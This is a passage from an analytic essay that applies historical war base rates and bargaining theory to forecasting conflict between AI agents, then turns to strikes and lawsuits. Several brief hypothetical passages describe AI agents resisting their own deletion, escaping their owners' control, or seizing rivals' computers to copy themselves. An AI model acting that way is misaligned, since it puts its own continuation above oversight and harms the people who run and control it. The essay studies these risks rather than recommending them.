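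The International Crisis Behavior project uses a stricter test. It counts a crisis only if a state's leaders see a serious threat, have limited time to respond and face a real possibility of military hostilities. Its *Version 16* dataset contains 512 crises between 1918 and 2021, about five a year. Rao calculates that 17 percent of the crises since 1945 reached full-scale war. Roughly a quarter involved no violence, a third minor clashes and another quarter serious clashes.

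The risk of escalation varies a great deal between crises. Rao finds that 61 percent of crises that began with a violent act escalated to serious clashes or full-scale war. The figure was 19 percent for crises that began with a non-violent military move, such as mobilising troops, and 23 percent for those that began with verbal, political or economic acts. When leaders thought their state's existence was at stake, 69 percent of crises escalated this far, compared with 37 percent when the stakes were lower.

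The table collects these figures. I have rounded them, and the dyad-year rates depend on the rough total of 800,000.

| What the rate measures | Period | Count | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one new interstate war in the world, per year | 1816–2007 | 95 wars in 192 years | 39% |
| A new war, per dyad-year | 1816–2007 | 95 wars in about 800,000 dyad-years | 1 in 8,400 |
| Two states at war with each other, per dyad-year | 1816–2007 | 966 of about 800,000 dyad-years | 1 in 830 |
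| Two states in a conflict with at least 25 battle deaths, per pair | 2025 | 8 of 18,528 pairs | 1 in 2,300 |
| Violence between neighbouring African ethnic groups, per potential case | 1960–1979 | about 20 of 38,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| War, per militarised dispute (Correlates of War) | 1816–2010 | 95 of about 2,450 | 3.9% |
| War, per confrontation (Gibler's project) | 1816–2014 | 80–90 of about 1,900 | 4–5% |
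| Full-scale war, per international crisis | since 1945 | – | 17% |

### Why the rates are so far apart

A crisis is more than 1,000 times as likely to involve a full-scale war as a pair of states is to begin one in a given year (a dyad-year). Most of this difference comes from pairs that never came close to fighting. Maoz and colleagues note that over 90 percent of pairs have never had a militarised dispute. Including them greatly increases the number of dyad-years but adds no wars.

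A few pairs of countries account for a disproportionate share of the conflict. Gibler and Miller (2023), in *Summary Statistics of the Militarized Interstate Confrontation Truly Dyadic, Dyad-Year (MIC-TDD) Data*, show that India and Pakistan were in a confrontation in 51 of the 68 years from 1947 to 2014, and North and South Korea in 58 of 66 years. The ten pairs with the most years of confrontation, out of many thousands of pairs, account for about 14 percent of the total. The average rate per pair per year is therefore far too high for Indonesia and Bolivia and far too low for India and Pakistan.

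The rate of war also depends on how researchers count large wars. Gibler and Miller's data have 8,412 entries, each covering one state's confrontation with another in a single year. War was the highest level reached in 1,538 of them, or 18 percent, which is about four times the rate per confrontation from the same project. A border skirmish between two states usually produces two entries, one for each side, while a world war produces hundreds because it involves many states and lasts for years.

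Researchers also have to decide which states in a large war fought each other. In the data on the 1991 Gulf War, Jordan is on the same side as Iraq, so pairing every state on one side with every state on the other would record a dispute between Jordan and every member of the coalition. Maoz and colleagues checked each pair and found that Jordan had received threats but had taken no military action.

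These decisions can change what we conclude about the causes of escalation. In Maoz and colleagues' data, disputes between two democracies have about 92 percent lower odds of becoming wars than other disputes, after accounting for factors such as trade and alliances. The effect disappears in two computer-generated datasets, mainly because they count some democracies, such as the United States and Finland, as having been at war with each other when they were on opposite sides in the Second World War but didn't fight each other.

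The 17 percent rate for crises is higher than the 4 percent rate for disputes mainly because the test for a crisis is stricter. An incident over a stray herd of sheep counts as a dispute but not as a crisis, because leaders don't expect it to lead to war. Differences in how the projects count wars probably also contribute. If 17 percent of the 512 crises since 1918 had involved full-scale war, there would be 87 such crises, but Correlates of War's long-run average implies only about 50 interstate wars over the same period. Presumably some wars involved several crises.

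### Whether war has become rarer

An average that goes back to 1816 would be misleading if war has become much rarer since then. The debate about whether it has become rarer has mostly concerned the great powers, the few strongest states of their time. Over the last few centuries they have fought each other about twice a century, which is a risk of about 2 percent a year. If that risk had stayed the same and each year were independent of the others, the chance of no great-power war between 1945 and 2022 would be 0.98^77, or about 21 percent.

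The long peace is a little surprising if the risk of war hasn't changed, but it could easily be luck. By 2026 the chance of so long a peace happening by luck had fallen to about 19 percent. The peace would have to last until about 2093 for that chance to fall below 5 percent.

The calculation also depends on how we classify the Korean War, in which Chinese and American soldiers fought each other from 1950 to 1953. If China was a great power at the time, there has been one great-power war since 1945. With an annual risk of 2 percent, the chance of at most one such war in 77 years is about 54 percent, so the record would not be surprising.

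Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, reached a similar conclusion about large interstate wars in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018). He built models in which the risk of war never changes and found that they often produce periods as peaceful as the decades since 1945, and others as violent as the period before. He estimated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it became a statistically significant trend.

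The political scientist Bear Braumoeller also doubted that war had declined. In *Only the Dead* (2019), he counted the cases in which two states used force against each other and divided the total by the number of pairs that could plausibly have fought, giving more weight to neighbours and great powers. He found no steady decline in this rate since 1800. Its average during the Cold War was higher than in any other period except the world wars. The rate fell around the end of the Cold War, but only to about its late nineteenth-century level.

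Steven Pinker, a psychologist, argues in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that the decline is real and that changes such as the spread of democracy and trade helped cause it. Other supporters of this view give more weight to nuclear weapons, which make war between great powers far more destructive. The evidence on trade is mixed. The political scientists Bruce Russett and John Oneal estimated in 2003 that moving a pair of states from low to high economic interdependence cuts the risk of a fatal dispute by 32 percent. That effect would be substantial but too small to explain the long peace on its own, and trade was at a record high just before the First World War.

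Nuclear weapons probably reduce the chance that a dispute will become a war more than they reduce the number of disputes. Nuclear-armed states still threaten each other and have crises, but they rarely let these escalate to war. One exception is the small war that India and Pakistan fought in 1999.

We can make a forecast without choosing between the two views. Suppose that, before looking at the record since 1945, someone thinks there is a 65 percent chance that the risk of great-power war stayed at 2 percent a year and a 35 percent chance that it fell to 0.4 percent. The chance of 77 years without such a war is about 73 percent at the lower risk and 21 percent at the higher one. The peace is therefore about three and a half times as likely if the risk fell, so the person should raise their estimate of the chance that it fell from 35 percent to about 65 percent.

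Even so, the estimated chance of a great-power war in the next 77 years is about 45 percent. It would be 55 percent if the person had started out 80 percent confident that the risk hadn't changed, and 35 percent if they had started out 40 percent confident. Eight decades of peace are therefore weak evidence about a type of event that used to happen about twice a century.

The choice of unit also affects this debate. Correlates of War lists 23 states in 1816, which form 253 pairs. If one war had broken out every two years throughout the period, the yearly chance of a war starting between a given pair would have been about one in 500 in 1816 and about one in 37,000 today. War would have become over 70 times rarer per pair while remaining just as common for the world as a whole.

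Similarly, the recent rise in conflict doesn't show that the old risk has returned. In *Conflict Trends*, a report for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, Rustad (2026) describes how several dormant border disputes have turned violent and adds that the trend has continued in 2026 with the war between the United States and Iran. But wars have always come in clusters. Researchers recorded no interstate wars between 2004 and 2010. If wars began at random, once every two years on average, about 3 percent of the gaps between them would last seven years or more, so we would expect about three such gaps among 95 wars. Seven quiet years or two violent ones therefore tell us little about the underlying rate.

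Researchers are even less certain about how deadly wars can become. Braumoeller fitted a curve called a power law to battle deaths in past wars, and it implies that one war in 200 would be at least twice as deadly as the Second World War. But Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman had found in 2009 that other curves fit the Correlates of War data about as well, and some make enormous wars much less likely. So we could not use a base rate for how often AI agents come into conflict to estimate how much damage those conflicts would do.

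### Which rate fits a dispute between AI agents

The rate per serious dispute seems to be the best starting point. A rate per pair would depend mainly on how many agents there are and how often they meet. There may eventually be millions of AI agents, most of which would have nothing to do with each other, so the rate per pair could be tiny even if agents nearly always fought when their goals clashed. A rate per year is also a poor guide, because states take weeks or months to get through a crisis, whereas two AI agents might have several disputes in a day.

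Someone who accepts this view might start with a risk of about 4 percent for a dispute in which one agent has threatened or used force, and about 17 percent if both the threat and the time pressure are severe. The risk would be higher still if an agent thought its survival was at stake, for example because its rival wanted to delete it. Whether to then raise or lower these figures depends on whether the causes of human wars would also affect AI agents.

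These starting figures may well be too high, because disputes appear in the data only after a state has threatened, displayed or used force. States settle many other disagreements through ordinary diplomacy, and nobody has a complete list of them. If nine out of ten conflicts of interest are settled that way, a 4 percent rate of war per dispute becomes 0.4 percent per conflict of interest. The International Crisis Behavior data include some "near crises", which stopped short of a full crisis, but these were also serious confrontations.

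There is also a good argument that the figures are too low, since they count only wars and many bargaining failures stop short of war. About three quarters of the crises since 1945 involved some violence. Even when nobody died, states often spent money on mobilising troops or lost trade. If we want to know how often AI agents would waste resources by failing to agree, the figure for human crises is closer to 75 percent than to 17. Strikes and lawsuits offer a way to measure less destructive failures.

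The rate of war per dispute also depends on which disputes occur. Leaders try to avoid crises that they expect to lead to war, so the disputes that do occur are partly those that leaders thought they could control. AI agents that are confident they can stop in time might threaten each other more often. They could then fight more often than states do, even with a reassuringly low rate per dispute.

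Finally, states may not be the right comparison. AI agents could be more like companies, criminal gangs or armed groups, which are smaller, more numerous and easier to replace. Rustad reports 75 conflicts between non-state groups in 2025, compared with eight between states. Drug cartels and militias clearly fight a lot, but this count leaves out the disputes they settled peacefully, so it can't show how often their disputes lead to fighting.

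Conflict can be frequent even if only a small share of disputes lead to war, as long as there are enough disputes. If 4 percent of disputes lead to war, the chance of at least one war in 100 independent disputes is about 98 percent. If AI agents failed to settle only 0.4 percent of serious disputes, a tenth of the rate for states, the chance would still be about 33 percent. States have had roughly five crises a year since 1918. Nobody knows how many serious disputes AI agents would have, and that number could matter as much as how well they bargain.

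## Whether the causes of human wars would act on AI agents

A past rate of war applies to a new kind of actor only if the causes behind it do. Suppose, hypothetically, that 4 percent of disputes between states end in war, and that a quarter of those wars happen only because a ruler wants glory. A forecaster who thinks AI agents wouldn't want glory should start from 3 percent. If AI agents also lacked something that keeps other disputes between states peaceful, the forecaster would have to raise that figure, but counts of past wars don't show by how much.

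In his 1995 article, Fearon sorts explanations for war into three kinds. Leaders may be irrational and neglect a war's costs or misunderstand how their actions could cause it. They may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. Or they may be rational, weigh all the costs and still fail to agree on a peaceful settlement.

The economist Christopher Blattman gives five causes of war in his book *Why We Fight* (2022). *Chris Blattman on the five reasons wars happen* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022) lists them as unchecked interests (leaders who bear few of the costs), intangible incentives (such as a desire for revenge), uncertainty, commitment problems and misperceptions. Blattman told E-International Relations that people often call uncertainty and commitment problems the rationalist causes. Fearon's model leaves out the other three.

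### What caused the wars of 1904, 1914 and 1939

The 1904 war between Russia and Japan is Fearon's main example of private information. The two governments exchanged proposals about Korea and Manchuria during 1903, but the Tsar made no real compromise. Russian leaders, like most European observers, believed they could almost certainly defeat Japan. When Japan's imperial council decided on war on 4 February, its chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. If the Russians thought their own chance was 90 percent (an invented figure), the two estimates add up to 140 percent, and no deal could have satisfied both sides unless war would use up more than 40 percent of the stake.

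Japan knew more than Russia did. Its intelligence service had a clear picture of Russian strengths and weaknesses in the region, and its leaders knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved their largely untested army. Britain, a recent ally, was the only European power with a good idea of that improvement. Japan couldn't convince the Russians with words alone, and revealing its war plan would have made victory less likely.

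Secrets probably weren't the whole cause. A fully rational Russian government would have wondered why an apparently weaker country kept pressing its demands, and might have inferred that Japan knew something Russia didn't. But the Russians assumed Japan was weak and expected it to settle for less. This looks at least partly like misperception, which better reasoning might have corrected.

In July 1914 Germany secretly backed Austria's plan to crush Serbia, and Russia warned that it would not tolerate this. German leaders discounted the warnings because they knew Russia had a reason to bluff. Jagow, the German foreign secretary, wrote on 18 July that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". When the German ambassador in London reported that Britain might join the war, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg suspected another bluff.

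Bethmann also hid the extent of German support for Austria. He feared that if it became known, Germany would look like the aggressor, which would lose him the support of the Social Democrats at home and turn British opinion against Germany. He therefore avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, and pretended to go along with its proposal for a peace conference. The British foreign secretary may not have realised until 29 July that he needed to give Germany a stronger warning, and by then it was harder for Austria and Germany to back down. Two AI agents that could inspect each other might still have this problem, because each might be hiding its plans from third parties whose support it needed.

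German leaders also feared that Russia was growing too strong. Russia could have promised not to exploit its future strength in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon doesn't think this fear was enough to cause the war, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. He thinks the fear made them more willing to run a risk of war that had other causes. The perceived advantage of striking first similarly added to those causes, because it meant that a few military moves were enough to commit both sides to war.

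The events of 1939 fit the theory of private information less well. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, wrote that this might be, but was not necessarily, the first step in an expansion eastwards. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions, partly because they didn't know what would satisfy Hitler. Powell accepts that this uncertainty shaped the 1930s, but Britain became readier to fight as it learned more.

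Suppose A has a 70 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the prize. A would accept 56 percent of the prize, which is what it could expect from fighting. That would leave B with 44 percent, while B could expect only 24 percent from fighting. In the standard model, a fully informed B therefore makes the concession, because it keeps the fifth that war would have destroyed. Britain would not make such a concession to Germany in 1939.

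One reply is that Germany was the uncertain side. Britain had backed down over Czechoslovakia, so Hitler might reasonably have expected it to do the same over Poland. Powell thinks this uncertainty could explain the outbreak of war and the quiet months that followed, but not why Germany planned an invasion of Britain and launched an all-out air offensive in the summer of 1940, when Hitler had good reason to know that Britain would fight.

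Another war that began in 1939 fits a commitment problem more closely. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they feared he would use the islands to press for more, as he had just done in the Baltic states. Both sides clearly wanted to avoid a war, but they fought one that winter.

If wars usually began as the 1904 war did, AI agents that could prove their strength to each other would fight less often than states. The British case is less reassuring, because an agent that learns exactly what its rival wants may decide to fight now rather than live with the result.

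### How much of the record the theory explains

Fearon offers his cases as illustrations, not as a sample of all wars. Many other wars have been blamed on one side misjudging the other's willingness to fight. Japan is said to have misjudged how long the United States would fight over the Pacific, North Korea to have misjudged whether the United States would defend the South, and the United States to have misjudged whether China would defend the North. But private information, wishful thinking or both could cause such misjudgments, and knowing that a government guessed wrong isn't enough to show which did.

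Fearon strictly separates these causes. If two analysts with the same information disagree because war is too complicated for either to work out, he calls this bounded rationality and leaves it outside his theory. Jonathan Kirshner, who published a critique of Fearon's private-information account in 2000, is one of several sceptics. A sceptic can fairly object that war is always too complicated for planners to work out, so the theory leaves out an ordinary cause of war. Fearon answers that we can't tell how much irrationality matters until we know what perfectly rational states would do.

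Scholars also disagree about the role of commitment problems in causing war. The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. The political scientist Erik Gartzke is much more doubtful. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), he argues that it is easier to see why states would start such a war than why they would ever stop. If A attacks and cripples a rising B, A becomes the side whose power will grow, and it can't credibly promise not to exploit its advantage. A rational war over shifting power should therefore continue until one side physically cannot go on. States would foresee this and avoid such wars in all but extreme cases.

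Powell's models avoid the difficulty by assuming that a war eliminates one of the two sides. Real wars often end with both still standing, so Gartzke's question is a good one. But some wars last as long as his argument implies. Powell notes that 13 of the 78 interstate wars from 1816 to 1985 lasted at least three years, and that these long wars were among the most destructive. If long wars are a rough sign of commitment problems, such problems would explain a minority of interstate wars but a large share of the damage. Gartzke adds that civil wars, in which believable agreements are harder to make, are more often fought to the finish.

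Laboratory experiments come closer than history can to showing what happens when one cause of war is removed. In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Quek (2015) had people bargain under different conditions to separate the effects of private information and the commitment problem. The commitment problem sharply increased the incidence of conflict. When power was shifting, private information made no significant difference to that incidence. Quek also examined Japan's decisions before it attacked the United States in 1941 and concluded that they supported the experimental result.

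The experiment is good evidence that shifting power can cause people to fight even when they have no secrets. It is weaker evidence that secrets don't matter, because the comparison involved bargainers who already faced a shift in power, and private information may have had little further effect on them. People in a laboratory also have far less to lose than governments do. Still, if the result holds more widely, being able to make binding promises would do more to keep AI agents at peace than being able to read each other's secrets.

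Other wars seem to be caused more by the people in charge. Modern War Institute's *The Five Reasons Wars Happen* explains Russia's invasion of Ukraine first by Vladimir Putin's freedom to ignore the interests of his soldiers and citizens, and then by his desire for glory. In UChicago News' *New book examines roots of violence, paths to peace*, Blattman says Russia invaded after propaganda, assassinations and support for separatists had failed. He thinks that fighting is usually costly enough to prevent war, but that Putin ignored most of the costs because he didn't bear them.

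There is similar evidence from democracies. Blattman told Thought Economics about a study of 150 years of votes in the US Congress, in which members with sons aged 18 to 24 tended to oppose conscription, while those with daughters or no children were more willing to vote for war. So the rate of war between states depends partly on how much of the harm reaches the person who decides, and the whole rate should not be attributed to failures between rational bargainers.

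### Why single wars are hard to predict

Even if private information caused every war, knowing this might not help anyone predict which disputes would end in war. Gartzke argues that two rational states will adjust their demands to anything they both know, so a state demands too much only because of something it can't know. Lake and Wan point out that outside observers can't know it either.

Gartzke compares this to poker. If players knew each other's cards, nobody with a losing hand would bet. They bet because they don't know who has the better hand. A spectator who can't see the cards may be able to tell which players are likely to stay in, but not who has misjudged the other. Similarly, he thinks researchers can learn to predict crises, but will probably do little better than chance at predicting which ones become wars. In statistical terms, the cause of war lies in the error term, the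 part of an outcome that a model's variables don't explain.

Gartzke's original example implied that about half of such crises would end in war. *Testing War in the Error Term* (Coletta and Gartzke 2003) corrected the calculation, which had left out A's own losses from fighting. Those losses make A demand less, as in the single-demand model. If A's losses would equal 20 percent of the stake and B's could be anything from 0 to 50 percent, the risk of war is 30 percent.

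Coletta and Gartzke concluded that the theory is harder to test than Gartzke had thought, because nobody can measure these costs well enough to know what rate to expect. But the correction also allows more predictions. If the risk depends on how much A would lose, crises in which war would be costlier should end in war less often. Some visible features of a crisis do seem to affect whether it escalates. In Rao's figures, crises that began with violence escalated about three times as often as those that began with a non-violent military move.

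For AI agents, this means a base rate might be reasonably accurate across thousands of disputes but of little use for predicting any one of them. Gartzke allows an exception for observers who can see what each side is hiding. Nobody had such access to both the Russian and the Japanese governments in 1904. A company that ran the agents on both sides of a dispute might be able to read both sides' private records, and so might foresee a clash and impose a settlement. That wouldn't work if rival companies or governments ran the agents.

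### What has kept war rare

The most obvious restraint on war is what each side stands to lose. An AI agent with a backup copy might lose little if an opponent destroyed it, so fear for its own survival might not hold it back. But its willingness to fight also depends on its goals. If it wants to protect a company's property, the destruction of that property counts as a loss. If it only wants to win a contract, it may ignore damage that its owner would care about, like a leader who sends other people's children to war.

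Leaders also lose political support when they break public promises, which makes their threats easier to believe. An AI agent with no voters would lack this way of showing resolve, though a binding commitment in its code could replace it.

The balance of power between states usually changes slowly, which is another restraint on war. A software update or a large purchase of computing power could change the balance between two AI agents much faster, which is part of Goldstein's argument about AI and humanity. But AI agents might find it easier to compensate each other. Gartzke suggests that a rising state could prevent an attack with a payment that it can't easily take back, such as technical assistance. An agent could give a rival a copy of its improved software and still have the original, whereas a state loses any territory it gives away. Sharing the software would keep the two agents equal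 as long as the advantage lay in software, not hardware.

First-strike advantages could also be different for AI agents. Fearon distinguishes three things that people mean by an offensive advantage. Only an advantage that improves the attacker's chance of winning creates the commitment problem that two gunslingers face. If attacking merely takes fewer resources than defending, there are fewer deals that both sides would accept, but there is no commitment problem. If new weapons make total victory and total defeat more likely, war may become less attractive to states that care mainly about survival. A cyberattack that disables a rival's defences would improve the attacker's chance of winning. Backups that an attacker can't reach would reduce that advantage.

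States also expect to deal with each other again, which gives them a reason to keep their word. Fearon's gunslingers lack this reason, because a dead gunslinger can't punish anyone for cheating. Repeated dealings would therefore restrain AI agents better if the agents could recover from a defeat than if a rival could delete them for good. The agents would also need a lasting identity, because an agent that exists for one negotiation has no reputation to protect unless others judge it by the model it runs on.

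Concern for reputation can also cause wars. Some people explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam as attempts to avoid looking weak to other countries. If thousands of agents run on the same model, a concession by one could encourage rivals to push all the others for concessions, so each agent might have more reason to refuse.

In the corrected calculation, trade can make war rarer by giving both sides more to lose. Gartzke's original argument implies that it shouldn't, because states that both know how much trade they would lose will adjust their demands. Suppose A's losses from war would equal 0.1 of the stake and B's between 0.1 and 0.4, which gives a 17 percent risk of war in the single-demand model. If war would also end trade worth 0.05 to each side, A's losses rise to 0.15 and B's lowest possible losses to 0.15, and the risk falls to zero. AI agents with different skills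 or resources might trade a great deal. Agents that are near-copies of each other would have less to exchange, and one that could take over its rival's computers and run copies of itself there might not need a trading partner.

Alliances can deter an attack, but they also create more hidden intentions for a rival to guess. In 1914 Germany had to guess what Britain would do as well as what Russia would do. AI agents could form coalitions and prove that they had joined, which would remove some of this guesswork. But if coalitions can form in seconds, the balance of power could change just as quickly.

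Countries with similar aims have fewer reasons to fight. In *Preferences and the Democratic Peace*, Gartzke (2000) reports that an index of how similarly countries vote at the United Nations accounts for much of the peace between democracies. John Oneal and Bruce Russett reply that countries vote alike because they are democracies, so the index may be measuring democracy. Shared goals would prevent many disputes between AI agents, but they wouldn't help agents that already had something to fight over. Even agents running on the same model could have opposing goals if they worked for rival owners.

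Norms can prevent settlements as well as wars. Leaders in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries could not trade land as easily as earlier princes, partly because of nationalist feeling at home. In 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war, but the two countries went to war anyway. AI agents would probably find it easier to accept money or a share of something else in place of land, unless the people they represent refused.

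Finally, unlike states, AI agents may have an authority above them. Agents inside a company or a country could face courts, owners and people who can switch them off. If these checks work, they remove much of the commitment problem. They would be least useful where an agent had escaped its owners' control or the owners were themselves hostile states.

The table gives a rough judgement on each cause and restraint, assuming capable agents that represent rival owners. Nobody has measured these effects. The last column refers to how often bargaining fails in a serious dispute, not how many disputes arise.

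| Cause or restraint | Compared with states | How sure | Effect on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Causes of war* | | | |
| Misperception and poor reasoning | Weaker, though errors may be shared | Fairly sure | Lower |
| Deciders who don't bear the costs | Stronger or absent, depending on the agent's goals | Very unsure | Either way |
| Glory, revenge and other intangible aims | Weaker, unless training or owners instil them | Unsure | Lower |
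| Private information | Weaker if agents can prove facts, otherwise similar | Unsure | Lower |
| Promises nobody can enforce | Weaker if agents can bind themselves | Unsure | Much lower |
| First-strike advantages | Stronger without secure backups | Very unsure | Higher |
| Clashing commitments | Stronger, because agents can bind themselves quickly | Unsure | Higher |
| Indivisible stakes | Weaker | Fairly sure | Slightly lower |
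| *Restraints on war* | | | |
| High costs of fighting | Weaker for agents that are easy to replace | Unsure | Higher |
| Slow shifts in power | Weaker, unless agents share improvements | Fairly sure | Higher |
| Repeated dealings | Stronger for lasting agents, absent for temporary ones | Unsure | Either way |
| Trade | Weaker between near-copies | Very unsure | Slightly higher |
| Alliances | Easier to prove and quicker to change | Very unsure | Either way |
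| Shared norms | Weaker at first, with no history behind them | Unsure | Higher |
| Outside enforcement | Stronger while people keep control | Fairly sure | Lower |

We can't add up the rows, because some effects depend on others. If agents can reliably bind themselves, fast power shifts matter much less, since the rising side can promise not to exploit its new strength. If they can't, fast shifts could be the largest difference between AI agents and states, and the rate of war between states would be too low a starting point for estimating conflict between agents.

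### Many copies of a few models

States have different governments, histories and advisers, so when one makes a mistake, the others won't necessarily make it too. Gartzke compares a rational state to an archer whose aim is right on average but who can't hit the same spot every time. Across many states, some will ask for too much and others for too little.

A million AI agents might run on only five or six models. If one model overestimated its chances in a fight, every copy would too, and the errors would not cancel out. This could make a large number of conflicts more likely even if the average failure rate stayed the same. Suppose 100 independent disputes each have a 0.4 percent chance of becoming a conflict. The chance of at least one conflict is 33 percent, and the chance of more than three is almost zero. If there is instead a 0.4 percent chance that a flaw in the model turns all 100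 disputes into conflicts, the expected number of conflicts is still 0.4, but there will be either none or 100.

Dependence also makes a peaceful record less informative. If agents settled 1,000 independent disputes without a failure, we could be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate was below about 0.3 percent. Statisticians adjust for related cases by dividing their number, n, by 1 + (n − 1)r, where r is the correlation between any two cases. With a correlation of only 0.1, 1,000 disputes carry about as much information as ten independent ones. After ten peaceful disputes, we could be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate was below about 26 percent.

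States aren't fully independent, since alliances drew many of them into the same world wars. But copies of a model can make the same mistake on the same day even in unconnected places. A new version could also replace the model everywhere at once, and the old version's record might then be little help in predicting how the new one would behave.

Copies dealing with each other would read the same evidence in the same way, and they might also avoid clashing demands. In the earlier game, each agent got 10 units if both made hard demands and 50 if both made soft ones. An agent that knows its opponent will reason exactly as it does can expect both to make the same choice, so it has a good reason to be soft. This helps less when the copies have different information or unequal positions, as they often would if they worked for rival owners.

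## Strikes and lawsuits as records of failed bargaining

Courts can hold companies, trade unions and people who sue each other to a settlement, but no court can do this with states. If AI agents can make binding promises, strikes and civil trials may therefore be a better guide to their disputes than war is. Both are costly, and the two sides would usually have done better to agree on the same terms earlier. Since the law enforces their agreements, broken promises probably explain few strikes and trials.

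Fearon notes that his analysis of war runs "exactly parallel" to research on bargaining before a trial. Early studies explained trials by the two sides' different expectations about the verdict, and later ones traced those expectations to private information about the strength of each side's case.

### How often negotiations end in strikes

*Strategic Bargaining Models and Interpretation of Strike Data* (Kennan and Wilson 1989) compares several models of strikes with evidence from Canada and the United States. According to *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere 2000), one of the main facts Kennan and Wilson wanted the models to explain is that strikes occur in only 10 to 20 percent of contract negotiations.

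The most detailed count is in *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining* (Cramton and Tracy, 1992), which covers 5,002 negotiations in the United States between 1970 and 1989, each involving at least 1,000 workers. Workers went on strike in 10 percent of them, and employers locked workers out in 0.4 percent. Another 47 percent led to a holdout, in which workers stayed on the job under the terms of the expired contract while talks continued. Holdouts are costly too, because workers may do no more than the rules require and customers may take their business elsewhere. In total, 57 percent of the negotiations involved a costly dispute.

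Most of these disputes were short compared with the contracts at stake, which lasted 2.7 years on average. The median strike lasted 27 days and the median holdout 32.

### How a strike reveals what a firm can afford

An example with invented numbers shows why a strike can happen even when both sides would keep any deal they signed. A firm and a union are negotiating a 1,000-day contract. The workers' output is worth either $100,000 or $90,000 a day, and only the firm knows which. If the union also knew, they would split the money evenly, so a prosperous firm would pay $50,000 a day and a struggling one $45,000. During a strike, neither side gets anything.

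A prosperous firm has a reason to claim that it is struggling, so the union ignores such claims. Suppose the union demands 50,000 and will accept 45,000 only after a strike of 91 days. A prosperous firm would make 50 million dollars by paying the full demand at once and slightly less by sitting through the strike and then paying 45,000, so it pays at once. A struggling firm would make 40 million by paying at once and about 40.9 million by sitting through the strike, so it chooses the strike, which convinces the union that the firm is struggling.

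The union could avoid any strike by asking for 45,000 at the start. But it does better on average with the higher demand if it thinks the firm is more than about 45 percent likely to be prosperous. So a rational union might accept up to a 55 percent risk of a strike. The strike would use up about 9 percent of the contract's value.

Ausubel and colleagues find some anecdotal support for this account in a documentary about the 1984 talks between General Motors' Canadian company and the United Auto Workers. In it, one union leader tells another that he might believe "that's all there is after a month, but not after five days."

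This is a signalling model, in which the firm proves its position by waiting. Kennan and Wilson also considered screening models, in which the union gradually lowers its demand and the firm accepts once the demand is low enough. In attrition models, each side tries to outlast the other and the loser concedes everything. Ausubel and colleagues set attrition aside because wage talks usually end in a compromise.

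### How well the model fits

In Cramton and Tracy's version, the firm's value can lie anywhere in a range, and the union chooses between a strike and a holdout. If the range extends 7 percent either side of the average, the model predicts disputes in 52 percent of negotiations, lasting 32 days on average. Disputes actually occurred in 57 percent of negotiations, and their median length was 37 days. To match the observed strike rate of 10 percent, Cramton and Tracy had to assume that about a fifth of unions would prefer a strike to a holdout.

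The match is less impressive than it looks, because Cramton and Tracy couldn't measure the uncertainty and chose the range that fit best. Ausubel and colleagues warn that researchers usually can't observe the private information even after the dispute, so they have a lot of freedom to pick assumptions that explain the facts.

Joseph Tracy ran a better test using share prices, which outsiders can see. He took the volatility of a company's share price as a sign of how uncertain its prospects were, and found that strikes were more common and longer where volatility was greater. The model predicts that wages should fall by about 3 percent for every 100 days of a strike. One study found this in American data, but another found no significant fall in Canada.

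The model also fits the 1980s less well than the 1970s. Cramton and Tracy's *Determinants of US Labor Disputes* (1994) examines how economic and policy changes alter a union's choice between a strike and a holdout. Unions probably shifted towards holdouts in the 1980s partly because employers became more willing to replace strikers after President Reagan fired the striking air traffic controllers in 1981. In *The Use of Replacement Workers in Union Contract Negotiations*, Cramton and Tracy estimate that a ban on replacing strikers would have raised the 1982–1989 strike rate by 3 percentage points, or almost a third. The strike rate therefore depends on the law as well as on what the two sides know.

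Their most surprising result is that, in the model, the cost of a dispute doesn't affect how often disputes happen or how long they last, even if a strike costs 100 times as much as a holdout. Suppose the workers in the example above hold out and production falls by only a tenth. The union can then win only a tenth as much from the firm, so a prosperous firm gains only a tenth as much by posing as a struggling one. It also loses only a tenth as much for each day it waits. Posing therefore still takes 91 days to become unprofitable, but the total loss is a tenth as large. This resembles the earlier finding that the risk of war stays the same if the cost of war and the uncertainty about it both double.

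### Which lawsuits reach trial

Trials are much rarer than strikes. U.S. federal courts closed 407,379 civil cases in the year to September 2025, and only 1,681 of them, or 0.4 percent, reached trial, according to U.S. Courts' *Table C-4. U.S. District Courts–Civil Cases Terminated, by Nature of Suit*. The 2012 edition lists 3,165 trials in 254,615 cases, or 1.2 percent.

The 2025 trial rate is low partly because of a single category of 162,125 personal-injury suits, of which 115 reached trial. Without them, the rate was 0.6 percent. The rate was 1.7 percent for ordinary contract suits between parties from different states and 6.2 percent for patent suits over generic drugs. These are all federal cases, and most American lawsuits take place in state courts.

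Some of the other 99.6 percent of cases ended without a settlement because a judge dismissed them or decided them without a trial, or because the plaintiff gave up. The total also includes prisoners' petitions and appeals over social security benefits, which hardly ever go to trial. Many of the parties who did settle had already spent months paying lawyers. The trial rate therefore measures only the most expensive kind of bargaining failure.

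George Priest and Benjamin Klein offered the best-known account of which suits go to trial in 1984. In their model, each side estimates the plaintiff's chance of winning. The plaintiff won't settle for less than the award it expects minus its trial costs, and the defendant won't pay more than the award it expects plus its own. They go to trial if

P − D > (C − S)/J,

where P is the plaintiff's estimate, D is the defendant's, J is the award, C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial and S is their combined cost of settling. If 100,000 dollars is at stake and a trial would cost the two sides 40,000 more than settling, they go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate is more than 40 percentage points above the defendant's.

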